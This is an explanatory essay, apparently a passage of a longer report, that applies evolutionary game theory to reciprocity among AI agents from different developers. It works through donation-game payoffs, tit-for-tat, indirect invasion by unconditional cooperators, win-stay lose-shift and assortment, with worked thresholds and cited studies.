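# Why reciprocity breaks down among AI agents from many developers

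## Reciprocity, open populations and selection among AI agents

Reciprocity means cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding help from those who do not. Biologists and economists use it to explain why unrelated, self-interested individuals help one another. The explanation works best when the same parties meet repeatedly and recognize each other. AI agents are programs, usually built on language models, that act for a user with little supervision. When many developers supply these agents, and the agents come and go or change while keeping the same name, neither condition is guaranteed.

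Suppose one purchasing agent, from developer A, buys supplies for a hospital, and another, from developer B, buys for a hotel chain. Each has just dealt with a supplier that the other is considering, and can send the other an honest report on late deliveries and hidden charges. Writing the report takes computing and approval time worth 1 unit to the sender, and having it saves the receiver 3 units. The agents decide at the same moment whether to send their reports, and they may never meet again.

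Game theorists call this a donation game. It is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs the giver c and brings the receiver b, with b larger than c. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the four payoffs as b − c, −c, b and 0. With b = 3 and c = 1 they come to this:

| Payoff to the hospital's agent | Hotel's agent cooperates | Hotel's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
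| Cooperate (send the report) | 2 | −1 |
| Defect (send nothing) | 3 | 0 |

Defecting, which here means staying silent, scores exactly 1 more in either column. If the hotel's agent sends its report, silence scores 3 instead of 2; if it sends nothing, silence scores 0 instead of −1. The same holds for the hotel's agent, so both stay silent and get 0, when each could have had 2 if both sent their reports. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models also tend to defect. It tested six models on four one-round dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points, and all but the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

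### When the same two agents meet again

Now suppose that after every exchange there is a probability δ, the continuation probability, that the same two agents deal with each other once more. With δ = 0.9 they can expect 1/(1 − δ) = 10 rounds in all. That makes room for tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Against it stands the defector, which never cooperates. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs*, work out the totals for each pairing:

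| Expected total payoff to | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (b − c)/(1 − δ) = 20 | −c = −1 |
| Defector | b = 3 | 0 |

Two tit-for-tat agents help each other in every round and collect 2 ten times. A defector takes 3 from a tit-for-tat agent in the first round and nothing afterwards. So a lone defector among tit-for-tat agents earns 3 where everyone else earns 20. The general condition follows in a few steps. Tit-for-tat holds its ground if (b − c)/(1 − δ) > b. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c > b − bδ, which simplifies to bδ > c, or

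δ > c/b.

In the running example the threshold is 1/3, and δ = 0.9 is well above it. A subtler cheat would alternate between defecting and cooperating, so that tit-for-tat keeps returning to cooperation. That earns (b − δc)/(1 − δ²), about 11 here, and it fails under the same condition.

In the right-hand column, a lone tit-for-tat agent among defectors earns −1 while they earn 0, so universal defection is also stable, whatever δ is. A mixed population can move toward reciprocity or defection, depending on its starting mix. If partners meet at random, tit-for-tat outearns defection once its share of the population exceeds c(1 − δ)/((b − c)δ). With δ = 0.9 that share is one in eighteen, so long relationships make reciprocity fairly easy to start as well as very hard to dislodge.

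All of this is direct reciprocity, in which an agent treats a partner according to how that partner has treated it. In indirect reciprocity, an agent treats a partner according to how that partner has treated others. When the hospital's agent meets a stranger, it looks up whether the stranger sent honest reports to previous partners, and helps or refuses accordingly. This can sustain cooperation between agents that will never meet twice. Nowak's corresponding condition is that the probability q of knowing a partner's reputation must exceed c/b. The agents must also share a social norm, which *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* splits into a rule for acting on reputations and a rule for updating them.

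### What it means for a strategy to be stable

Invasion is the spread of a strategy that starts rare in a population playing something else. Researchers use several tests of whether a strategy can resist invasion, and these tests give different results.

The oldest of these stability concepts is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. It permits ties, so a newcomer may earn exactly what the residents earn. Selection does not remove such a neutral mutant, so it can spread by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example in which a tie of this kind lets a newcomer replace the residents, because two newcomers do better together than two residents do.

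Evolutionary stability, a concept that John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s, closes that gap. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every rival strategy M, either S earns more against S than M does, or the two earn the same against S and S earns more against M than M earns against itself. Tit-for-tat meets the first condition against defectors, because it earns 20 against itself and a defector earns only 3 against it. It meets neither condition against unconditional cooperators, which cooperate whatever the partner does, because everyone in that mixture cooperates in every round and earns 20. Tit-for-tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium in the running example, but it is not evolutionarily stable once unconditional cooperators are possible. Defectors can then invade in two steps, a process known as indirect invasion.

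Both tests are static, whereas replicator dynamics describe how the mix of strategies changes over time. In each period, a strategy's new share of the population is its old share times its payoff divided by the average payoff, so strategies that earn more than average grow and those that earn less shrink. If half the agents cooperate and half defect in the one-round game, and every agent has a base income of 10 from other business, cooperators average 10.5 and defectors 11.5. The cooperators' share falls from 50 to about 48 percent in one period and keeps falling. If the same population plays the repeated game, with tit-for-tat in place of plain cooperation, tit-for-tat averages 19.5 and defection 11.5, and tit-for-tat's share rises from 50 to 63 percent in one period.

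### What "reproduction" means for software

Purchasing agents don't have offspring, but selection can also work through copying. Suppose each player occasionally compares its earnings with those of another player chosen at random. If the other player earned more, the first adopts its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this copying produces replicator dynamics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A hotel chain that switches to the hospital's purchasing agent because it saves more money is doing roughly the same thing.

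Copying can happen at several levels. Users switch products, developers imitate a competitor's design, and engineers reuse prompts or model weights that worked. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde describes high-earning agents being "copied, selected, or used more often". *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the whole trained model as an organism whose descendants are produced by fine-tuning, retraining, or distillation, which trains a new model on an old one's outputs. Selection then occurs only if success in deployment makes a model more likely to have descendants. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), 512 simulated users each choose a model and a general attitude for their assistant, and less successful users imitate more successful ones. The simulation shows the direction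 of selection pressure but, as its authors acknowledge, gives no timescale.

Inheritance and variation are also visible outside simulations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and found that traits drifted in consistent directions over the generations, from restrictive licences to permissive ones and from many languages to English only. The trees don't measure earnings, though, and a trait can drift for reasons unrelated to payoff.

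Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection among AI agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for pay over 25 rounds. All ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given before any request. When an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in a market that fined wrong answers, but fell to 10 percent in one that charged for the length of the output and paid for any answer, right or wrong. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback. In a control with random replacement, accuracy drifted upward, if anything, so the rewording itself is unlikely to explain the fall.

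Nobody in that market was playing a donation game, but keeping track of partners also takes output. A market that charges for output could therefore gradually eliminate this habit, even if nobody intended that.

Selection can also favour reciprocity. Tewolde and colleagues scored their six models on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, then ran replicator dynamics to simulate users moving to better-performing models. In one-round games, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. When the same partners met repeatedly, with δ = 0.8, it rose from 0.587 to 0.992. This is close to the best case for reciprocity, but it comes from a closed population in which no new model could enter and none of the six changed.

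The analogy with biology is weaker where developers change agents deliberately, as they usually do, because mutations have no purpose. Boudry and Friederich make this point in *The Selfish Machine* against the claim that natural selection will give AI systems selfish drives. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that the claim does not follow without showing which kind AI undergoes. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. A single developer is a breeder, and can keep selling a cooperative agent even if it earns a little less. A market of many developers is more like an ecosystem, since no developer decides what the others release.

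Directed search can also speed up adaptation. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove that in their model blind selection can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare, because its few carriers have to multiply. Inherited learning removes that wait, and deliberate search among variants is faster still, provided the learning is effective enough. Their populations adapt to an environment and do not play against each other, so the result applies only loosely here, but it suggests that agents could find a profitable way to exploit tit-for-tat without waiting for it to arise by chance. In the same model, more search toward the wrong target produces the wrong behaviour sooner, while the measured score keeps improving.

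Evolutionary stability protects against rare mutants, but a developer can change every copy of its agent overnight with a software update. How much this matters depends on δ. At 0.9, tit-for-tat starts to lose only when defectors make up more than 94 percent of the population. At 0.4, the condition δ > c/b still holds and a lone defector still fails, but tit-for-tat needs a share of three quarters to stay ahead, so one developer with 30 percent of the market could tip the whole population into defection with a single release. A developer that wants to repair the damage can also use an update to move the population back toward cooperation.

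### What the classic result takes for granted

The condition δ > c/b assumes that an agent faces the same partner again, recognises it, correctly remembers what the partner did, and meets only strategies from a fixed list. An open population, where agents can leave and new agents and strategies can enter, weakens some of these assumptions more than others.

Of the conditions reciprocity depends on, memory is the one AI agents meet most easily. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* says direct reciprocity becomes difficult in large human populations partly because it requires perfect recall, but software can easily log every exchange. However, agents can still misinterpret what happened. If a failed connection looks like a refusal to help, two tit-for-tat agents begin to punish each other even though neither refused. In a very long game, even a small rate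 of such errors halves their average payoff, from 2 a round to 1, unless they forgive some defections.

An agent may not keep the same partner, or may fail to recognise it. The hotel chain may change supplier, which ends the relationship and lowers δ. Developer B may replace the model behind the agent but keep the name, so that the hospital's log describes a partner that no longer exists. An operator can also drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. Suppose an agent playing tit-for-tat recognises a returning partner with probability p and otherwise treats it as a stranger, which means cooperating. A defector then collects b again each time it goes unrecognised, and the condition for sustaining cooperation becomes pδ > c/b. With c/b = 1/3 and δ = 0.9, the agent needs to recognise its partners a little over 37 percent of the time. That is not demanding,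 but it assumes that relationships last ten rounds on average. At δ = 0.4, the threshold rises to 83 percent.

An open population has no fixed list of strategies, because any developer can add one. A strategy that is stable against existing rivals may therefore not be stable against new ones. Replicator dynamics do not capture this, because they change only the proportions of strategies already present. Under them, a population made up entirely of cooperators would stay that way forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other learning rules, under which players work out what an absent strategy would earn and adopt it if it beats the average. A developer with a simulator and a few copies of its competitors' agents can do the same.

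## How unconditional cooperators let defectors in

Tit-for-tat keeps defectors out, but it cannot keep out unconditional cooperators, which earn exactly what it earns. At first these newcomers do no harm, since everybody still helps everybody. But they go on helping partners that never help back, so defectors that would fail among reciprocators can do well once unconditional cooperators are common. With all three strategies, the expected totals in the running example (b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9) are:

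| Expected total payoff to | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Defector | 3 | 30 | 0 |

Reciprocators and unconditional cooperators earn the same until a defector appears, so the share of agents using each strategy drifts at random, depending on who happens to copy whom. Suppose developer A removes the step in which a hospital's purchasing agent checks whether its partner sent its last report. The hospital saves as much as before because every partner still sends reports, so nobody has a reason to notice the change.

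Let z be the share of unconditional cooperators, with tit-for-tat making up the rest. A lone defector collects b in every round from an unconditional cooperator, but only once from a tit-for-tat agent. It earns more than the residents if

zb/(1 − δ) + (1 − z)b > (b − c)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and simplifying gives zbδ > bδ − c, so defectors invade when

z > 1 − c/(bδ).

In the running example, this threshold is 17/27, or about 0.63. A defector's expected payoff is 16.5 when half the population cooperates unconditionally and 21.9 when 70 percent does, compared with 20 for residents.

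Short relationships lower the threshold a great deal. At δ = 0.4, one unconditional cooperator in every six agents is enough to let defectors in. Very long relationships barely raise the threshold, because it can never exceed 1 − c/b, which is two thirds here.

Generous tit-for-tat forgives each defection with some probability q. By the same formula, a defector profits from a population of such agents once q exceeds 1 − c/(bδ). A series of updates that each make agents slightly more lenient can therefore let defectors in by raising q past this threshold, even if no agent becomes fully unconditional.

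### Invading is not the same as taking over

Defectors that get in when unconditional cooperators reach 63 percent of the population do not necessarily win. As they spread, they hurt unconditional cooperators more than tit-for-tat, because an unconditional cooperator loses 10 in each relationship with a defector and tit-for-tat loses only 1. In replicator dynamics, with x as the share of defectors and y as the share of tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat's payoff exceeds the population average by x(18y − 1). So whenever defectors are present, tit-for-tat grows if it holds more than one eighteenth of the population, the same share it needs to get started among defectors.

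In the continuous-time version of the dynamics, when a few defectors enter a population of 80 percent unconditional cooperators and 20 percent tit-for-tat, they grow to about 30 percent and then die out. The population that remains is 31 percent unconditional cooperators and 69 percent tit-for-tat, which makes it more resistant to defectors than before. Defectors take over completely only if unconditional cooperators have first drifted above 94 percent.

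This recovery depends on long relationships. At δ = 0.4, tit-for-tat must make up three quarters of the population to grow, so defectors take over as soon as unconditional cooperators pass one quarter.

### Why no strategy closes the gap

A cleverer form of reciprocity does not solve the problem. García and van Veelen's *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) proves that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is robust against indirect invasions if the continuation probability is high enough. For every equilibrium, there is a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage.

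In a population where everyone cooperates, nobody observes how an agent would respond to defection, so that response can change without affecting anyone's payoff. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) shows that selection therefore puts no pressure on the response to defection among fully cooperative strategies that remember only the last round.

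Universal defection can also be undermined by a neutral strategy that drifts in. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) describe how this can begin with suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. Among defectors it always defects, so it earns the same as they do and can spread by drift. Once it is common, an agent can profit by cooperating in the first two rounds and copying its partner after that. In the running example, this agent loses 1 in the first round, but its partner cooperates from the second round on, and it ends with 17, while two suspicious tit-for-tat agents earn 0 from each other.

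García and van Veelen also simulated the whole process. Their agents were finite automata, simple machines with a list of internal states, each of which specifies a move and which state follows if the partner cooperates or defects. Tit-for-tat needs two states, but they set no limit on the number of states. A mutation could add or delete a state, change a move or redirect a transition, so any automaton could eventually arise from any other.

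The runs used populations of 512 and 1,024 agents and typically started with every agent defecting. In each generation the program paired agents at random, let them play with δ = 0.75, and copied them into the next generation in proportion to their payoffs. One agent in 10,000 mutated. The payoffs were those of the running example with 1 added to each.

Average payoffs rose and fell repeatedly as the population moved between cooperation and defection. To find out why, the researchers classified each departure from an equilibrium by whether neutral mutants had made it possible. Such departures, called indirect invasions, accounted for more than 80 percent of the total in populations above 500, and up to 100 percent at 1,000. Strategies have more difficulty spreading against selection in larger populations, so almost all departures there depend on neutral mutants.

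García and van Veelen conclude that intelligence offers little protection against collapses in cooperation. Their proof covers all deterministic strategies based on the history of play, however complex, including any that a more capable agent could compute. They think the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise. The proof shows that collapses will happen but not how often, so capable agents might still cooperate for much longer between them. It also assumes random matching, which van Veelen and colleagues relaxed in 2012 by letting similar strategies meet more often than they would by chance.

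### Which newcomers arrive

Most models assume that every strategy is equally likely to appear as a mutant. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested how much this assumption matters. They took the eight deterministic strategies that respond only to the partner's last move and wrote each as three binary digits, for the opening move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection. With 0 for cooperate and 1 for defect, the unconditional cooperator is 000, tit-for-tat is 001 and the defector is 111.

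When any strategy could mutate into any other, tit-for-tat was the most common over a wide range of conditions. When a mutation could change only one digit of a strategy's code, that range shrank sharply, and defectors overtook tit-for-tat under much weaker selection. This may be because tit-for-tat is one change away from unconditional cooperation, while a defector needs two changes to become tit-for-tat.

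The direction of mutation matters even when mutations are rare. In that case, the long-run balance between two strategies depends on how often each mutates into the other, multiplied by the chance that a single mutant then takes over the population. A strategy that is one-tenth as likely to take over can still prevail if it arises more than ten times as often.

In an open population of AI agents, developers determine which strategies arrive through the agents they release. Software edits resemble the one-digit case more than the uniform one, since deleting a rule about uncooperative partners is a small change, while turning an exploitative agent into a reciprocator requires changing both its opening move and its replies. Releases also aren't random. If developers train agents to be helpful, and some of those agents keep helping partners that exploit them, as language models have done in experiments,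 unconditional cooperators will arrive more often than a uniform model predicts.

García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, raise the same problem for agent designers, who have to ask "is my agent interacting with agents of a different internal architecture". They argue that cooperation is fairly easy to stabilise for someone who knows every strategy that might invade. Designers will seldom know this, because García and Traulsen think the algorithms inside commercial agents are unlikely to become fully transparent.

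### How long cooperation lasts between collapses

A population that cycles between cooperation and defection can still cooperate most of the time. In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) found that finite populations moved from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. The populations could spend almost all their time at tit-for-tat, even though defection was the only strategy that scored strictly higher against itself than any other strategy scored against it.

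This is one of the better results for reciprocity, but it depends on including only three strategies. Two of them are cooperative, so even a population changing at random would cooperate most of the time. When García and Traulsen included all eight strategies that respond to the partner's last move, cooperation fell modestly but noticeably.

Population size also matters, because a small population can escape from defection quickly, while a large one may stay there for a very long time. In the running example, three tit-for-tat agents in a population of 20 are enough to outearn the defectors, so a single mutant needs to be copied only twice by luck. In a population of 10,000, it takes 557 tit-for-tat agents, and until there are that many, they earn less than the defectors and can increase only by luck.

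*Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) reaches a more favourable result for large populations by allowing a wider range of strategies, including ones that cooperate with some probability. Two kinds of strategy appear far more often than expected by chance. Partners aim for the payoff of mutual cooperation and punish a player that won't accept it. Rivals aim never to earn less than the other player. Tit-for-tat and its generous variant are partners when relationships are long enough, and defectors are rivals. In a game of finite expected length, no strategy can be both, because a partner is never the first to defect and a rival is never the first to cooperate.

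Large populations and stable relationships favour partners, while small populations and brief encounters favour rivals. In a group of a few agents, an agent can gain as much by harming a competitor as by helping itself. Software developers can also create rivals through the objective they choose, for example by tuning a purchasing agent to come out ahead of the other side in every deal instead of to save its client money.

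Unconditional cooperators are neither partners nor rivals. They accept any outcome, and Hilbe and colleagues note that such strategies could be called submissive. In very large populations with no limit on the length of the game, partners are robust, meaning that no single mutant has more than a 1/N chance of taking over, where N is the number of agents. But a neutral mutant has exactly that chance, so this robustness does not rule out a takeover by unconditional cooperators.

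### When the newcomer is not quite neutral

In the cases described so far, unconditional cooperators spread only by luck, but selection helps them if agents make mistakes. An unconditional cooperator doesn't retaliate against an accidental defection, so it avoids the cycles of reprisal that can halve tit-for-tat's earnings. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives this as the reason unconditional cooperators can easily invade a tit-for-tat population.

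*Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives payoffs for games of unlimited length. If cooperating gives the partner b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the cooperator, and agents make a wrong move in 1 percent of rounds, an unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat agents averages 1.95 per round, nearly twice what those agents earn from each other. Selection then raises unconditional cooperators to about 99 percent of the population, far above the share at which defectors profit. In the paper's model of unconditional cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat agents, with errors, rare mutations and a large population, defectors end up taking over the whole population. Tit-for-tat's disadvantage is smaller in ten-round relationships, because many end before anyone makes a wrong move, but unconditional cooperators still earn more.

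The effort of keeping track of partners also favors unconditional cooperation. Suppose checking lowers a tit-for-tat agent's payoff by k per round. When its partner is a defector, checking saves it c, the amount an agent gives up by helping, in every round after the first. Tit-for-tat earns more than unconditional cooperation only if the share of defectors exceeds k/(cδ). If k is 0.01, a hundredth of c, that share is 1.1 percent. Below it, agents that have stopped checking earn more. A market that charged for every word of output would have much the same effect.

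*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) shows that, without mutation, defectors eventually take over an infinite population if checking partners' behavior reduces reciprocators' payoffs at all. With mutation, the population can cycle between strategies instead. In one example, checking reduces the payoff by 0.04 a round, compared with a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation, and 8 percent of defectors' copies become unconditional cooperators. Defectors are then nearly absent except during brief spikes.

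*In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) reports that costs also make defection the only evolutionarily stable strategy. But if the costs are small enough, nearly neutral mutants can still drift in and open a path out of full defection.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Agents that play win-stay, lose-shift benefit from mistakes. Each repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs, 3 or 2, and switches if it earned 0 or −1. Suppose two such agents are cooperating and one defects by accident. The defector earns 3 and defects again, while its partner earns −1 and switches to defection. Both earn 0 in that round, so both return to cooperation in the next.

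Against an unconditional cooperator, however, the same accidental defection earns the win-stay agent 3, so it keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. In a very long game with rare errors, the win-stay agent averages 2.5 a round and the unconditional cooperator averages 0.5. Since two win-stay agents average nearly 2 with each other, unconditional cooperators cannot drift into a win-stay population. Without errors, the win-stay agent would never start defecting against its partner, and unconditional cooperators would again do as well as win-stay agents.

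Win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable to defectors because it cooperates with them in every second round. A defector among win-stay agents averages b/2, so win-stay holds only if b − c > b/2, or b > 2c. Imhof and colleagues prove that when all four strategies are present in a large population with rare mutations and errors, win-stay prevails if b is above 2c and defection prevails if it is below. In their calculations for 10,000 agents with c = 1, win-stay had a 6 percent share at b = 2, 97 percent at b = 2.5 and nearly 100 percent at b = 3. Tit-for-tat never reached 2 percent, but without it the threshold for win-stay rises to 3c or more, because tit-for-tat is what breaks up a population of defectors.

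With b = 3 and c = 1, the running example meets the lower condition. It is less clear whether real agents would, because the result assumes that both sides move at the same time. Software agents often take turns, each replying to the other's latest message, and win-stay, lose-shift doesn't correct errors when moves alternate. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* found in simulations that simultaneous moves led to more cooperation than alternating ones, and that cooperation was unlikely to evolve in either case when relationships lasted fewer than about ten rounds. Developers might also hesitate to sell an agent that keeps cheating an unconditional cooperator after doing so once by accident.

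### A steady supply of defectors

The drift towards unconditional cooperation begins when defectors disappear, so a few defectors can prevent it if they keep arriving. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) use this to make the best case for reciprocity in a changing population, in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*. They simulated 100 agents choosing among defection, unconditional cooperation and a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten. An agent that cooperated gave up 0.7 of what its partner gained, which makes reciprocity hard to sustain. Each time an agent revised its strategy, it either adopted one at random or considered copying an agent that earned more.

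When agents adopted strategies at random in 0.4 percent of revisions or fewer, almost all of them defected almost all the time. When the rate was between about 2.5 and 6 percent, most agents were reciprocators and the cooperation rate was about 90 percent. New reciprocators kept appearing in defecting populations until there were enough of them to benefit, and new defectors kept appearing in cooperative populations, which made checking on partners worthwhile. At much higher rates, defection became common again because random changes switched reciprocators to other strategies before their numbers could build up.

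Some turnover can therefore help reciprocity, if it brings in a mixture of strategies. In the running example, when 1 percent of the population defects, tit-for-tat earns 0.09 more per relationship than unconditional cooperation. That is less than half a percent of its earnings, but among thousands of agents it is enough to outweigh chance. A marketplace operator could create this advantage by running a few test agents that defect. Their share of the population would have to exceed k/(cδ), or agents would still do better by not checking.

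### Drift or design

Chance alone spreads unconditional cooperation slowly in a large market. If neither cooperative strategy has any advantage over the other, the copies of a single unconditional cooperator in a population of N agents have a 1 in 0.63N chance of reaching the 63 percent threshold before they die out. That is 1 in 630 for a population of 1,000 and 1 in 630,000 for a population of a million. When each strategy holds half the population, its share typically moves by 5 percentage points per generation (the time in which every user has one chance to switch) among 100 agents, and by 0.05 points among a million. Drifting to the threshold in a population of a million would take on the order of a million generations.

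The size of these shifts, however, depends on the number of independent decisions. If a million agents all run on the products of 20 equally sized developers that copy one another, shares move by about 11 points a generation, as they would in a population of 20.

Developers' design choices can also spread unconditional cooperation without any drift. A developer with two thirds of the market could push the population past the threshold with a single release of agents that never withhold help. Developers could also cross the threshold gradually by removing retaliation from a fraction of their agents in each generation. Toupo and colleagues model this kind of one-way change from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation, using somewhat different payoffs and games of unlimited length. Their equations imply that if checking doesn't lower an agent's payoff, defectors take over when more than about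 14 percent of tit-for-tat's copies become unconditional cooperators in each generation. At lower rates, cooperation can survive, either in a steady mixture of strategies or in cycles.

When relationships are long, tit-for-tat can recover from a small share of the population because defectors drive out unconditional cooperators. A developer can also prevent this recovery by keeping an unconditional cooperator on the market despite its losses, which leaves defectors with agents to exploit. If half of all agents in the running example are permanently unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat must make up 31 percent of the whole population to outearn defectors, instead of 6 percent. If more than 63 percent are, no share is large enough, and every agent free to change its strategy earns more by defecting.

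## Assortment: how often like meets like

Defectors benefit from unconditional cooperators only if they meet them. When matching is random, the first few defectors in a cooperative population meet almost only cooperators. If defectors met each other more often, more of their encounters would be with partners that give nothing.

Assortment, written r, measures how strongly agents tend to meet their own type, from 0 (all matching is random) to 1 (agents meet only their own type). *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (Cooney, Allen and Veller, 2015) uses a definition that the biologist Alan Grafen proposed in 1979. With probability r, an agent meets one of its own type, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population, which may also be of its type.

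*Repeated games with partner choice* gives an equivalent formula that a marketplace operator could apply to a log of encounters. In this formula, r is the probability that an agent of a given type meets its own type, minus the probability that an agent of another type meets that type. Suppose tit-for-tat agents make up 20 percent of a market. If 28 percent of their partners and 18 percent of other agents' partners play tit-for-tat, r is 0.10.

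The subtraction matters when one model is popular. If one developer supplies 60 percent of all agents and matching is random, 60 percent of those agents' encounters are with each other. But 60 percent of a rival's agents' encounters are also with them, so r is still zero.

### How much assortment cooperation needs

Take unconditional cooperators and defectors in the one-round game, with x as the cooperators' share. A cooperator always pays c, and it receives b with probability r + (1 − r)x. A defector pays nothing and receives b with probability (1 − r)x. The difference between their payoffs is rb − c, so cooperators earn more when

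rb > c.

The share x has dropped out, so the condition is the same whether cooperators are rare or common. Repeating the game doesn't change it either, because neither strategy responds to its partner. In the running example (b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9), r must exceed one third.

Biologists know this condition as Hamilton's rule, in which r stands for genetic relatedness. Rankin and Taborsky (2009), in *Assortment and the Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity*, point out that assortment calculated this way equals relatedness under a standard definition. The rule also carries over to finite populations. Cooney and colleagues derive a formula for a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a population of defectors, divided by a lone defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators. For the donation game, this ratio reduces to exp[w(N − 1)(rb − c)], where N is the population size and w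 is the strength of selection. Any increase in r raises the ratio, but it exceeds 1 only when rb > c.

One third is a lot of assortment. Tit-for-tat needs far less to get started among defectors, because two tit-for-tat agents that find each other earn so much. While they are rare, they earn (b − c)/(1 − δ) with probability r and lose c otherwise, and the defectors around them earn 0. They therefore spread when r(b − c)/(1 − δ) > (1 − r)c, or

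r > c(1 − δ)/(b − δc).

With the example's numbers, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. At r = 0.05, the first few tit-for-tat agents therefore earn slightly more than defectors and no longer depend on luck to spread. Shorter relationships raise the threshold, which reaches 0.23 at δ = 0.4.

Assortment also makes it harder for defectors to get back in. Let z again be the share of unconditional cooperators in a population where everyone else plays tit-for-tat. A few defectors now earn their usual takings only in the 1 − r of encounters that are random, and nothing in the rest. They invade if

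(1 − r)[zb/(1 − δ) + (1 − z)b] > (b − c)/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to z > [(b − c)/(b(1 − r)) − (1 − δ)]/δ. Some values are:

| Assortment (r) | Share of unconditional cooperators that lets defectors in, δ = 0.9 | The same share, δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 58% |
| 1/3 | 100% | 100% |

At r = 1/3, a defector collects 30 from each unconditional cooperator it meets, but a third of its encounters are with other defectors and earn nothing. It therefore averages 20, the same as the residents. Even with assortment, unconditional cooperators earn the same as tit-for-tat, so their share still drifts, but it must rise further before the drift does damage. A little assortment helps most when relationships are short. At δ = 0.4, r = 0.1 doubles the threshold.

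### Repetition and assortment together

Developers might release many more than three strategies. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) allowed any strategy that a finite automaton can encode to appear as a mutant. With repetition alone, defection was "substantially more frequent" than cooperation. When a small amount of assortment was added, selection favoured high levels of cooperation, and the cooperating strategies were conditional, as in reciprocity.

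The thresholds above suggest why a little assortment is enough. Indirect invasions can move a population out of defection as well as out of cooperation, so the level of cooperation depends on how long the population stays in each state. A small r hardly changes a cooperator's average partner, but it lets rare reciprocators spread among defectors and lengthens the path from cooperation back to defection.

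This weakens the case that reciprocity can support cooperation on its own, but it is encouraging for anyone who can arrange some assortment. In the Max Planck Society's *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), García describes the recipe for human cooperation as "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition".

According to the same press release, too much repetition can harm cooperation when assortment is already strong, because reciprocity can also protect defection. Suppose r is 0.4 in the running example, which is enough for unconditional cooperation to win in a single round. In the repeated game, however, the residents might cooperate only in every second round and stop helping any partner that departs from this pattern. They earn about 10.5 per relationship. A newcomer that cooperates in every round earns 20 with its own kind but loses 7 with each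 resident, for an average of 3.8. By punishing deviation, the residents keep the newcomer from spreading, even though everyone would be better off if all agents cooperated in every round.

Dividing a population into groups can also reduce cooperation. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) models agents that play only within their own group and imitate mostly group members. Compared with one well-mixed population of the same total size, the groups cooperated more when the benefit of cooperation was small and less when it was large. Successful cooperative groups attract imitators from outside, but each group is also a small population, which favours rival strategies. Splitting a market into many small closed platforms might therefore do more harm than good if agents compete mainly with others on the same platform.

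Assortment also can't easily replace recognition. Rankin and Taborsky studied generalized reciprocity, in which an agent helps its next partner if its last partner helped it, regardless of who they are. This would suit agents that can't tell partners apart. Without assortment, the strategy can't hold out against both defectors and unconditional cooperators. Assortment doesn't make it stable in the ordinary donation game, because defectors invade when rb is below c and unconditional cooperators invade when rb is above c. It becomes stable only if mutual help has diminishing returns, and then only in a narrow range of r. For example, if two cooperators earn 1.75 each instead of 2, and generalized reciprocators help in half of their first encounters, r has to lie between 0.375 and about 0.41.

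### What would make AI agents meet their like

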